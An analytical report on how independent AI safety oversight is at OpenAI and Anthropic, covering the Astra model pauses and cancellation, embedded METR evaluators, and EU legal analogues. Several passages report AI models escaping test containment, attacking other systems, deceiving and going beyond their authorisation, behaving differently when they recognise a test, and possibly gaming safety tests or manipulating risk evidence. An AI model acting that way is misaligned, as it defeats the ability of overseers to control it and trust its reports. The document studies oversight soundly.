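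Whether OpenAI still has a head of preparedness could help settle the question. In May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems as separate posts and let either person propose changes to it. In its August reply, OpenAI mentioned only a head of safety. If the company has kept a head of preparedness with dedicated staff and a budget, its denial is right in substance. If the post no longer exists, the Financial Times was closer to the truth, even if every specialist is still doing the same work.

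### The pause before the first Astra model

The reorganisation came during a difficult summer for OpenAI's safety staff. In July, models that the company was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into other organisations' systems. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still planning the update on 18 August.

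OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. This was the first time it had paused any part of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

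OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security but paused many other tasks. On 1 September, the company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later, it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The pause is evidence that safety concerns could delay a model, but the delay ended within a month and the model still went on sale.

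The company's long account of the August pause does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have pressed for the pause, approved it or merely heard about it. Altman and his staff could also have ordered the pause without the committee, since leadership controls development.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to launch in October. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

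Jain said OpenAI scrapped the release because the model had done badly on tests of whether it behaved as intended. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026).

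The decision to hold the model back had a commercial cost. OpenAI had a launch date and customers waiting. The decision came the day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and Jackson reported that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. This is good evidence that a company with a stake in a model will sometimes hold it back.

The cost was probably smaller than losing a whole product line, though. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions. By 10 November, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed two other models from the 6.1 series, Sol and Terra. Investors had also begun to react badly to news about unsafe models, so releasing this one could have been expensive too. Some people suspected a publicity stunt meant to make the technology look powerful. Jackson doubted this, partly because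 many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous.

It is harder to tell how strict the bar was. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a close call, but Jain's description sounds more like a clear failure. A decision against release in a close call would be especially reassuring, because a stake in the outcome can most easily bias judgement in such cases.

On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have become stricter during September. Publishing both models' scores on the same tests, along with the pass mark,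 would show which explanation is right.

### Who made the decision?

The public accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, for example, reported that OpenAI "has chosen not to release" the model. Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but that does not show that she made it, and the framework does not give her position the final say.

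If the company followed its framework, Altman or someone he designated made the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra do not fit neatly into the framework's three areas, none of which covers deception as such. But once a model is highly capable in one of those areas, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards would hold if the model itself misbehaved. One way is to run tests showing that the model rarely deceives people and stays within its instructions. Astra was probably as capable at cyberattacks as its predecessor, and if so, it could have failed this requirement.

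Jain's team might instead have recommended dropping the model before formal review, with the research leaders' agreement. That would suggest that safety staff have real influence even without formal authority to stop a release. If Altman wanted to go ahead and the committee forced him to stop, the case would be the best evidence so far that the committee works. Nothing published favors that version or rules it out, and the committee's part in the decision remains unknown.

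Jackson praised the decision but objected that OpenAI was the one making it. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models during testing and had been slow to tell the Australian government about one incident. Its competitors also had strong reasons to release models that a more cautious company would hold back. Jackson therefore wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they were safe enough. The September decision weakens the case that OpenAI never holds back, but it does little to weaken Jackson's argument, because one good decision does not bind the company's leaders or their competitors in the future.

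### What outsiders can learn about the committee

Official documents establish the committee's formal powers well, and OpenAI's statement about o1 shows that the committee reviewed at least one model's safety results around the time of its launch.

There is almost no public evidence of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses its powers. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. There are good reasons for this discretion, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and directors may speak more frankly in private. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee actively scrutinizes releases or approves whatever it receives.

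Even a strong committee might halt few releases, because staff who expected it to object might fix or drop a doubtful model first. A published count of halts would therefore be less useful than knowing how often the committee asked for more tests, how many of its requests changed a launch, and how long it had to study the results.

OpenAI could publish such figures once a year without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses. It could also state, for each major release, whether the committee reviewed the model before or after leadership approved it. The attorneys general could ask for the same information privately, since OpenAI made its commitments to them. The outside assessors now working inside the company might also see some of the committee's work, if their agreed scope covers the board.

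## Anthropic's safety officer and the evaluators inside AI companies

The chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's competitors, shares the final decision on a model's risks with a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also has outside evaluators working in its offices, and OpenAI announced a similar scheme in November 2026. These evaluators do not build or sell the models, but they need the companies' permission to examine them, and at least one receives money from a company.

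### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, establishes the safety officer's post. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, makes the officer responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and interprets unclear rules.

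The policy does not name the officer, but in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone else may hold it now. Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Both men had senior technical jobs at the company while responsible for judging whether its models were safe enough.

This conflict of role resembles the one at Uber, where the head of operations also did the safety manager's job. Co-founders usually own shares too, which would add a conflict of interest. But a chief scientist can interpret a strange test result and has the standing to tell a research team to wait, while a compliance officer with no research background might struggle to do either. Outsiders could judge the arrangement better if Anthropic published how often the officer had refused or delayed a request.

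Anthropic's policy on conflicts of interest is stricter for outside reviewers than for its own safety officer. An organisation that formally reviews the company's risk assessments may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither may the people who carry out the review or their managers, who also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company. The policy sets no such conditions for the officer, even though the officer can approve a release and outside reviewers can only comment on one. A co-founder with shares could therefore serve as the officer but not as an outside reviewer.

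### Who can overrule the officer

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Specialists inside the company draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the safety officer. These two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.

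The policy does not specify what happens if Amodei and the officer disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. If Amodei can replace the officer, a refusal might not last long. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness, since its members depend on the company's leadership for reappointment.

After the two executives approve the report, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, receive it with the internal comments. The board oversees the chief executive, so it could presumably still intervene, but the policy gives no procedure for doing so.

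The exception is when Anthropic argues that a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This takes the final decision away from the two executives when competition is most likely to affect their judgement. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor without mentioning board approval. Anthropic's rule would be stronger if it specified who decides whether the argument has played a major part.

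Amodei and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense because the technology changes quickly, but it also gives the people who must follow the rules regular chances to propose looser ones.

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send these reports to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who made the report from retaliation. It gives the board a quarterly update on all reports, including those it could not substantiate, and must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves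 a material safety risk.

On paper, this is safer than Boeing's system, in which a report could reach the employee's own managers. But nothing published shows whether Anthropic's staff trust it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. They can raise concerns, but the policy does not give them authority to stop a release.

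### Who drafts the assessment and who checks it

The policy does not require the specialists who draft a Risk Report to come from outside the teams that trained the model. People who trained it will know where to look for faults, but they already have a side before they see the evidence, as the partisans did in Babcock and colleagues' bargaining experiments.

Anthropic has used a separate internal review to reduce this problem. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Four people wrote the report, and two others, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review that Anthropic published alongside it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*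 (2025) identifies the internal reviewers as the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

Publishing the reviewers' names and comments makes it harder for a company to hide disagreement. The reviewers still worked for Anthropic, so they were independent of the report's authors but not of the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review conducted before the company starts using a new model internally. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the report's misalignment assessment. Claude is an odd choice to review an assessment of whether Anthropic's models can be trusted, though it may well catch errors that people miss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that once AI can automate AI research, models might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence.

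A full outside review is compulsory only if the public report leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important and Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also request an outside review at any time. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their views will usually arrive after Amodei and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic hopes that the outside review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

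### METR's October 2026 review

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments since the 2025 pilot. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of the August report's section on misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

The section's argument rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is unlikely. Other claims concern safeguards that would probably limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong. The remaining two are that the company has considered the right threats and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

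In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough, which is closest to the first of Anthropic's claims. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

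This makes the reviewers' agreement less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic is trying to make each model more capable than the last, and a conclusion that depends on limited capability may not hold for the next one. Their conclusion would have been more likely to last if the safeguards had convinced them.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but doing so made its monitoring look better.

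Weak methods matter even when an assessment concludes that risk is low. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that a weak assessment flags half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. If it doesn't flag this model, the chance of danger falls only to about 6%. An assessment that flagged 90% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would lower it to about 1%.

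The review was "relatively lightweight", and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to older terms that let Anthropic veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

The review is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that could have blocked the criticism. But if Anthropic had vetoed a review, the public would probably never have learned of it, so published reviews alone cannot show how much the veto mattered.

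### The terms for embedded evaluators

Anthropic had changed those terms for METR five days earlier. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious users or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace.

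OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had already let independent teams test early versions of its models before release, and before GPT-5's release they examined risks such as deception and offensive hacking. An embedded evaluator may be able to see much more than the finished model, including how the company trains it and what happens when staff use it internally.

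| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Risk assessments, with a broader promised role that includes checking safety commitments and reporting incidents | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | What each assessor needs for its agreed scope |
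| Payment | METR accepts no money from AI companies | METR accepts none, while the position of the other three is unclear |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

The broader role at Anthropic comes from a September essay in which Amodei promised that evaluators would also examine the processes used to train models. That would involve them early enough to ask for changes. OpenAI's narrower scopes may let each organisation concentrate on what it knows best, but all four organisations could miss something that falls between two scopes.

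A request to delay publication can matter as much as a redaction. If an assessor finds a serious fault before a launch but publishes the finding two months afterwards, customers will have used the model without knowing about the fault. There may also be a good reason to wait, such as giving OpenAI time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it. A fixed maximum delay would make it harder to use security as a pretext for keeping faults from customers.

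Anthropic likens its arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison exaggerates the evaluators' power. A bank can't dismiss its examiners over findings it dislikes, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

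The evaluators can still influence a release by persuading staff or warning the public. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which companies must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to accept such decisions unilaterally.

Anthropic also uses Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as evaluators, but gives them less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. It was also in early discussions with the AI company Hugging Face. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, even though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat experiment supports that view, although central payment was only one part of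 the reform it tested.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that one contract may not make it dependent, but it sells AI services to clients, so it has a commercial reason to want people to trust advanced models. METR avoids the financial problem, but evaluators who use Anthropic's offices, computers and internal tools depend on the company operationally.

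### How narrow the redactions were

Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) highlighted that the final terms let evaluators publish without a veto. Since Anthropic had earlier sought that control, this was a real concession.

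Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given METR extensive private data, and METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

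That explanation is plausible, because competitors would want to know how a company speeds up its research, but it is hard to check. METR reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement about evidence from which another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

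The terms do give readers some protection, because they let METR disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends heavily on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reader who knows that most of the best evidence is missing can give the conclusion less weight, though it is hard to know how much less.

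METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such disagreements can matter because the policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research. An embedded evaluator who thinks the company is wrong can say so publicly, but can't trigger the requirement.

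### Are the evaluators independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set out conditions for embedded evaluation in an open letter. One condition is that AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions whether the Forum's own members meet it. AI companies already have internal safety teams, so an outside evaluator adds much less if it is not independent.

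Bak-Coleman describes a network in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. Many of these organisations have grown with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much work on AI risk. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce, so two of OpenAI's four assessors are connected through him. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity whose pooled funds have supported METR.

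The argument is partly about appearances. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded charities that then funded the companies' environmental inspectors. METR's conflict of interest policy includes a similar test, in which staff imagine publishing full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less.

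METR's published rules address some of this criticism. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Its many funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive losing any one company's goodwill.

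These rules deal with direct payments from AI companies better than with money from people tied to those companies. They don't appear to rule out donations from the companies' investors or former employees. METR also accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs to test their models but which is valuable even though it isn't cash.

But Bak-Coleman's evidence shows only that connections exist, not that they biased any findings. A donor who also invests in an AI company is a more distant influence than the clients in Moore and colleagues' experiments, and nobody has measured whether having such a donor changes an evaluator's conclusions.

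The direction of such a bias is also unclear. Many funders in the network support evaluation because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate the danger, whereas one worried about the value of an investor's shares might play it down. These pressures might not cancel out, since they could affect different people or findings.

The need for access is a more direct problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledged that METR's need for good relations with the companies had influenced how it ran the process and pushed back on redactions. This is stronger evidence than a diagram of connections, because an organisation has little reason to admit such an influence if it does not exist. The admission does not show that METR changed any conclusion.

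Gyges also raises concerns about personal relationships, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant could not audit people they had lived with or dated, and that METR might have to disqualify itself under the same standard. The comparison is fair, but such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and METR could keep the affected individuals off a particular assessment without withdrawing altogether.

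Working inside Anthropic could strengthen these ties. Evaluators who eat lunch with the people they assess may find it harder to write a damning report about them. Moore and colleagues' experiments tentatively support this worry. A company could rotate its evaluators every year or two to limit this effect, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

Gyges also doubts that METR has enough staff. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so six people at Anthropic would equal about a quarter of that. METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors. Working at both companies could help it notice when one has weaker safeguards than the other, but any mistake in its methods would affect both, and it has to keep each company's secrets from the other.

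METR's record is some evidence that these pressures have not silenced it. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The criticisms in October and November were also unwelcome for a company trying to show it took safety seriously. The pressures could still have milder effects, such as leading METR to choose a gentler word or accept a disputed redaction.

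A better test would give the same confidential evidence to METR and to a team with different funding and few social ties to the industry, such as one from a government institute or a university. If the two teams repeatedly reached different conclusions, differences in independence or expertise could explain why.

### Advising and auditing the same model

An evaluator can also have a conflict of role when no money or friendship is involved. If it advises a company on making a model safe and later audits that model, it may have to judge whether its own advice worked. Proposals for third-party audits in 2026 therefore included a rule that the same body should not both advise on a model's safety and audit that model.

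METR's work shows how easily advising AI companies and evaluating them can overlap. It developed an early version of the idea behind the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that safeguards should increase as models become more capable. In 2025 it recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release publicly. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. By October, METR was judging how much Anthropic's monitoring reduced the risk from the company's models.

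This earlier work does not appear to have made METR protective of the monitoring, since METR thought the system was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The risk would be greater if METR had designed the repairs. An audit is of little use if the auditor can't tell the company what is wrong, so a sensible rule would let auditors report faults but have other people design the fixes.

"The same model" would also need a careful definition. Companies reuse monitoring systems and training methods, so advice on one model can shape the next. A rule limited to models with the same name would miss much of this overlap, but a rule covering every related model could exclude almost everyone who knows enough to do the audit.

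Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment on a draft Risk Report, and it may commission a public review of the finished report. Its policy does not require different organisations to do these two jobs. The company also plans to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That work looks easier to separate from advice, because an auditor can check whether the board received a document on time without having helped to write it.

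Strict auditing rules may also require more assurance than evaluators can provide. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young for confident talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to be proved wrong. A model might also score well on a safety test because training has taught it to pass that kind of test.

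Cotra proposes making more of the evidence public so that researchers can argue about it and develop shared standards. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If other researchers could repeat an evaluator's tests, they would have less need to investigate its donors and friendships. In the assessment of Anthropic's research in November, they could not repeat the tests behind most of the evidence that METR considered most important.

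## Ways to separate the roles, and what they cost

The right safeguard depends on how the second role does harm. A rule against auditing one's own advice would help keep an evaluator like METR objective, but it would not keep a shuttle attendant from missing a cyclist while answering a question.

| How the second role does harm | Safeguards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Takes attention from the watch | No other duty while on watch, rotation, a second person | Wages |
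| Bends judgement | Separate pay and targets, review by someone with no stake | Reviewers' time, and some inside knowledge |
| Weakens the power to stop | Separate reporting line, protection from dismissal, a record of every stop and override | Slower decisions, and less control for managers |

### Keeping other work away from the watch

The simplest rule is that whoever is watching the system has no other duty until somebody relieves them. Uber adopted this rule after the Tempe crash by giving the labelling to the person in the passenger seat. But the rule removes only the distractions an employer assigns. People who do nothing except watch still lose attention, so they also need to take turns. In the vigilance experiments, at least half of the final loss in vigilance came within 15 minutes, which suggests turns much shorter than the two hours the MultiCAV bus drivers settled on. Those drivers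 had to take over every few minutes, and an operator with a duller job would need relief sooner.

A second person can host passengers or rest while the first watches. Each may assume the other is watching, a danger also faced by the two overseers of Gaube and colleagues' hiring system. An employer can reduce this risk by assigning one person to watch at any given time and having the pair announce each handover aloud, as airline pilots do with the controls.

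The Boca Raton advertisement gives enough detail to estimate the cost. Circuit asks operators to be available between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. and pays $19 an hour plus tips. If the shuttle ran for all 12 hours, a second person at the same rate would add 12 × $19 = $228 a day in wages, or $83,220 a year per shuttle if it ran every day. Payroll taxes, training and cover for absences would be extra.

A cost of $228 a day comes to 86 cents a rider at the Las Vegas shuttle's average of about 22 riders an hour, and $3.80 a rider at five riders an hour.

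Whether a second wage is worth paying for depends on how much harm a second person would prevent, which nobody has measured. If the city valued preventing a death at $13 million, and counted only deaths, the wage would pay for itself by preventing one death in every 156 years of service by a single shuttle. A slow shuttle might not kill anyone that often even with a distracted attendant, so the case for a second wage would probably have to include injuries too. The case is much stronger for a test car that runs unfinished software at 44 mph.

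A cheaper option for a shuttle is to let the operator answer questions only at stops and play a recorded explanation of the technology between them. Some riders would find this unfriendly, but it costs almost nothing and prevents conversation from distracting the operator while the shuttle is moving.

### Reviewers with no stake in the answer

To protect a safety reviewer's judgement, an employer should not tie the reviewer's bonus to revenue, user numbers or the launch date. Shares are harder to deal with, because AI companies use them to attract staff. A reviewer who holds $2 million in company shares and expects a delayed launch to cut the share price by 3% would expect to lose $60,000 on paper if the launch were delayed. The company could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, but it would have to pay them a lot to compete with what its own researchers earn.

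Changing how the reviewer is paid would not be enough. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee still gave company valuations that favoured the side they had advised. The reviewer therefore also needs to be someone who did not build the model and will not be held accountable for its sales.

People seem to absorb a bias as they read the evidence, so the order of work matters too. A company can set the pass mark before anyone sees the test results, and ask reviewers to write down their verdict before they hear the product team's view. If it has several qualified reviewers, it can also assign them at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors, so that a product manager cannot pick a lenient one.

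### Making it safe to stop the system

An overseer who has judged the danger correctly still needs to be able to act on it. The main structural safeguard is a separate reporting line, in which managers who don't need the system to launch set the overseer's tasks, pay and promotion. A company that gives a whole team a separate reporting line, along with its own positions and budget, has an independent safety function.

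Overseers have to be protected not only from dismissal but also from milder penalties, such as the salary decisions that Boeing's managers still controlled after the reorganisation. The protection should also continue after overseers leave the job, or a manager can wait until they move to another post and penalise them then.

The third safeguard is a record of every stop and every override, including warnings after which the system kept running. Each entry needs the time, the reason, the name of whoever decided to continue or restart, and what happened afterwards. With enough entries, an outsider could check whether the outcome of a warning depended on who received it.

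Sterz and colleagues warn that having to report every override can discourage people from intervening. The burden would be lighter if the software logged the basic facts and someone other than the overseer completed the entry.

### Why a data protection officer may not check their own work

EU data protection law already combines several of these safeguards in one post. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), many organisations that handle personal data must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them and monitors whether they comply. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, sets the conditions for the job. The table lists its most relevant paragraphs, and the last column is an interpretation.

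| Paragraph | What the organisation must do | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involve the officer properly and in good time in all data protection issues | Early knowledge of problems |
| 2 | Provide resources, access to the data and the means to keep up expertise | Time and understanding |
| 3 | Give no instructions about the officer's tasks, never dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them, and let the officer report directly to top management | Freedom to object |
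| 6 | Ensure that any other duties do not cause a conflict of interests | Judgement |

Despite its wording, the ban on a "conflict of interests" in paragraph 6 also covers conflicts of role.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the test in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC worked for the German company X-FAB and chaired its works council, which represents the staff. In 2015 X-FAB and other companies in its group also appointed him their data protection officer. They removed him in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority of Thuringia, a German state. FC sued to keep the post and won in two German courts before the Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

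The Court held that data protection officers may have other jobs, but not ones that could impair their work as officers. In particular, they may not decide the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because they must review those decisions independently. National courts must judge each case on its circumstances, including the organisation's structure and internal policies. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court upheld FC's removal. It reasoned that a works council decides which employee data to request and how to use them, so its chair would be checking his own decisions.

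A similar test for AI would bar anyone who decides a system's purpose, or how to build and run it, from also being its independent overseer. Uber's head of operations would have failed this test. A shuttle attendant would pass it, because explaining the technology to riders doesn't involve making those decisions, but might fail the broader test of whether another duty could interfere with monitoring the shuttle.

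German law lets an employer remove certain data protection officers only for just cause, and protects their employment for a year after they leave the role. In the same judgment, the CJEU accepted that countries may give officers more protection than the GDPR does, as long as this doesn't force an organisation to keep an officer who is unqualified or has a conflict of interests. An AI company that made its safety officer very hard to dismiss would need the same exceptions.

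Regulators have enforced the rule. Berlin DPA's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022) announced a fine of 525,000 euros for the subsidiary of an online retail group. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two service companies that processed personal data for it, so he was monitoring companies he ran. The authority had warned the subsidiary in 2021 and found a year later that nothing had changed. It reduced the fine because the subsidiary cooperated and ended the conflict during the proceedings. The fine was not yet legally binding when it was announced.

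The authority based the fine on the conflict itself and did not accuse the officer, in its announcement, of overlooking any particular violation. An advantage of banning conflicting duties in advance is that a regulator doesn't have to prove what was in someone's mind, which the National Academies committee considered usually impossible.

However, the legal commentary *Position of the Data Protection Officer* notes that the officer has no power to give instructions. An officer can object to a risky use of data and tell the chief executive, but cannot stop it. The GDPR therefore gives the overseer little power to intervene, though it protects their judgement and job. The Berlin case shows that a regulator can enforce the ban, but not that officers without conflicts protect people's data better.

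### How much independence EU AI law requires

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 38(6) for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so an overseer may still have sales targets. Its closest structural safeguard is Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. That protects against one person's mistake, but both people may have the same manager and the same reason to want a match.

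These duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems.

The EU asks companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models for more independent oversight. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how these companies can meet their safety and security duties, and describes a division of responsibilities that counts as meeting the code's measure on the subject. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the management of those risks, and must not also be responsible for research or product development. A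 board committee or other independent body oversees them all, and an internal auditor or similar person checks that the arrangement works.

This model is close to the X-FAB test, because it keeps the people who make the main decisions from being the only ones who check those decisions. A chief science officer who ran a company's research could not fill the monitoring role. The company could still give that person another safety post, as long as somebody else did the monitoring.

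Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to give risk staff the independence and incentives they need to assess risks without bias. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the code into a company policy, with sections on risk responsibilities, resources, risk culture and independent outside assessors.

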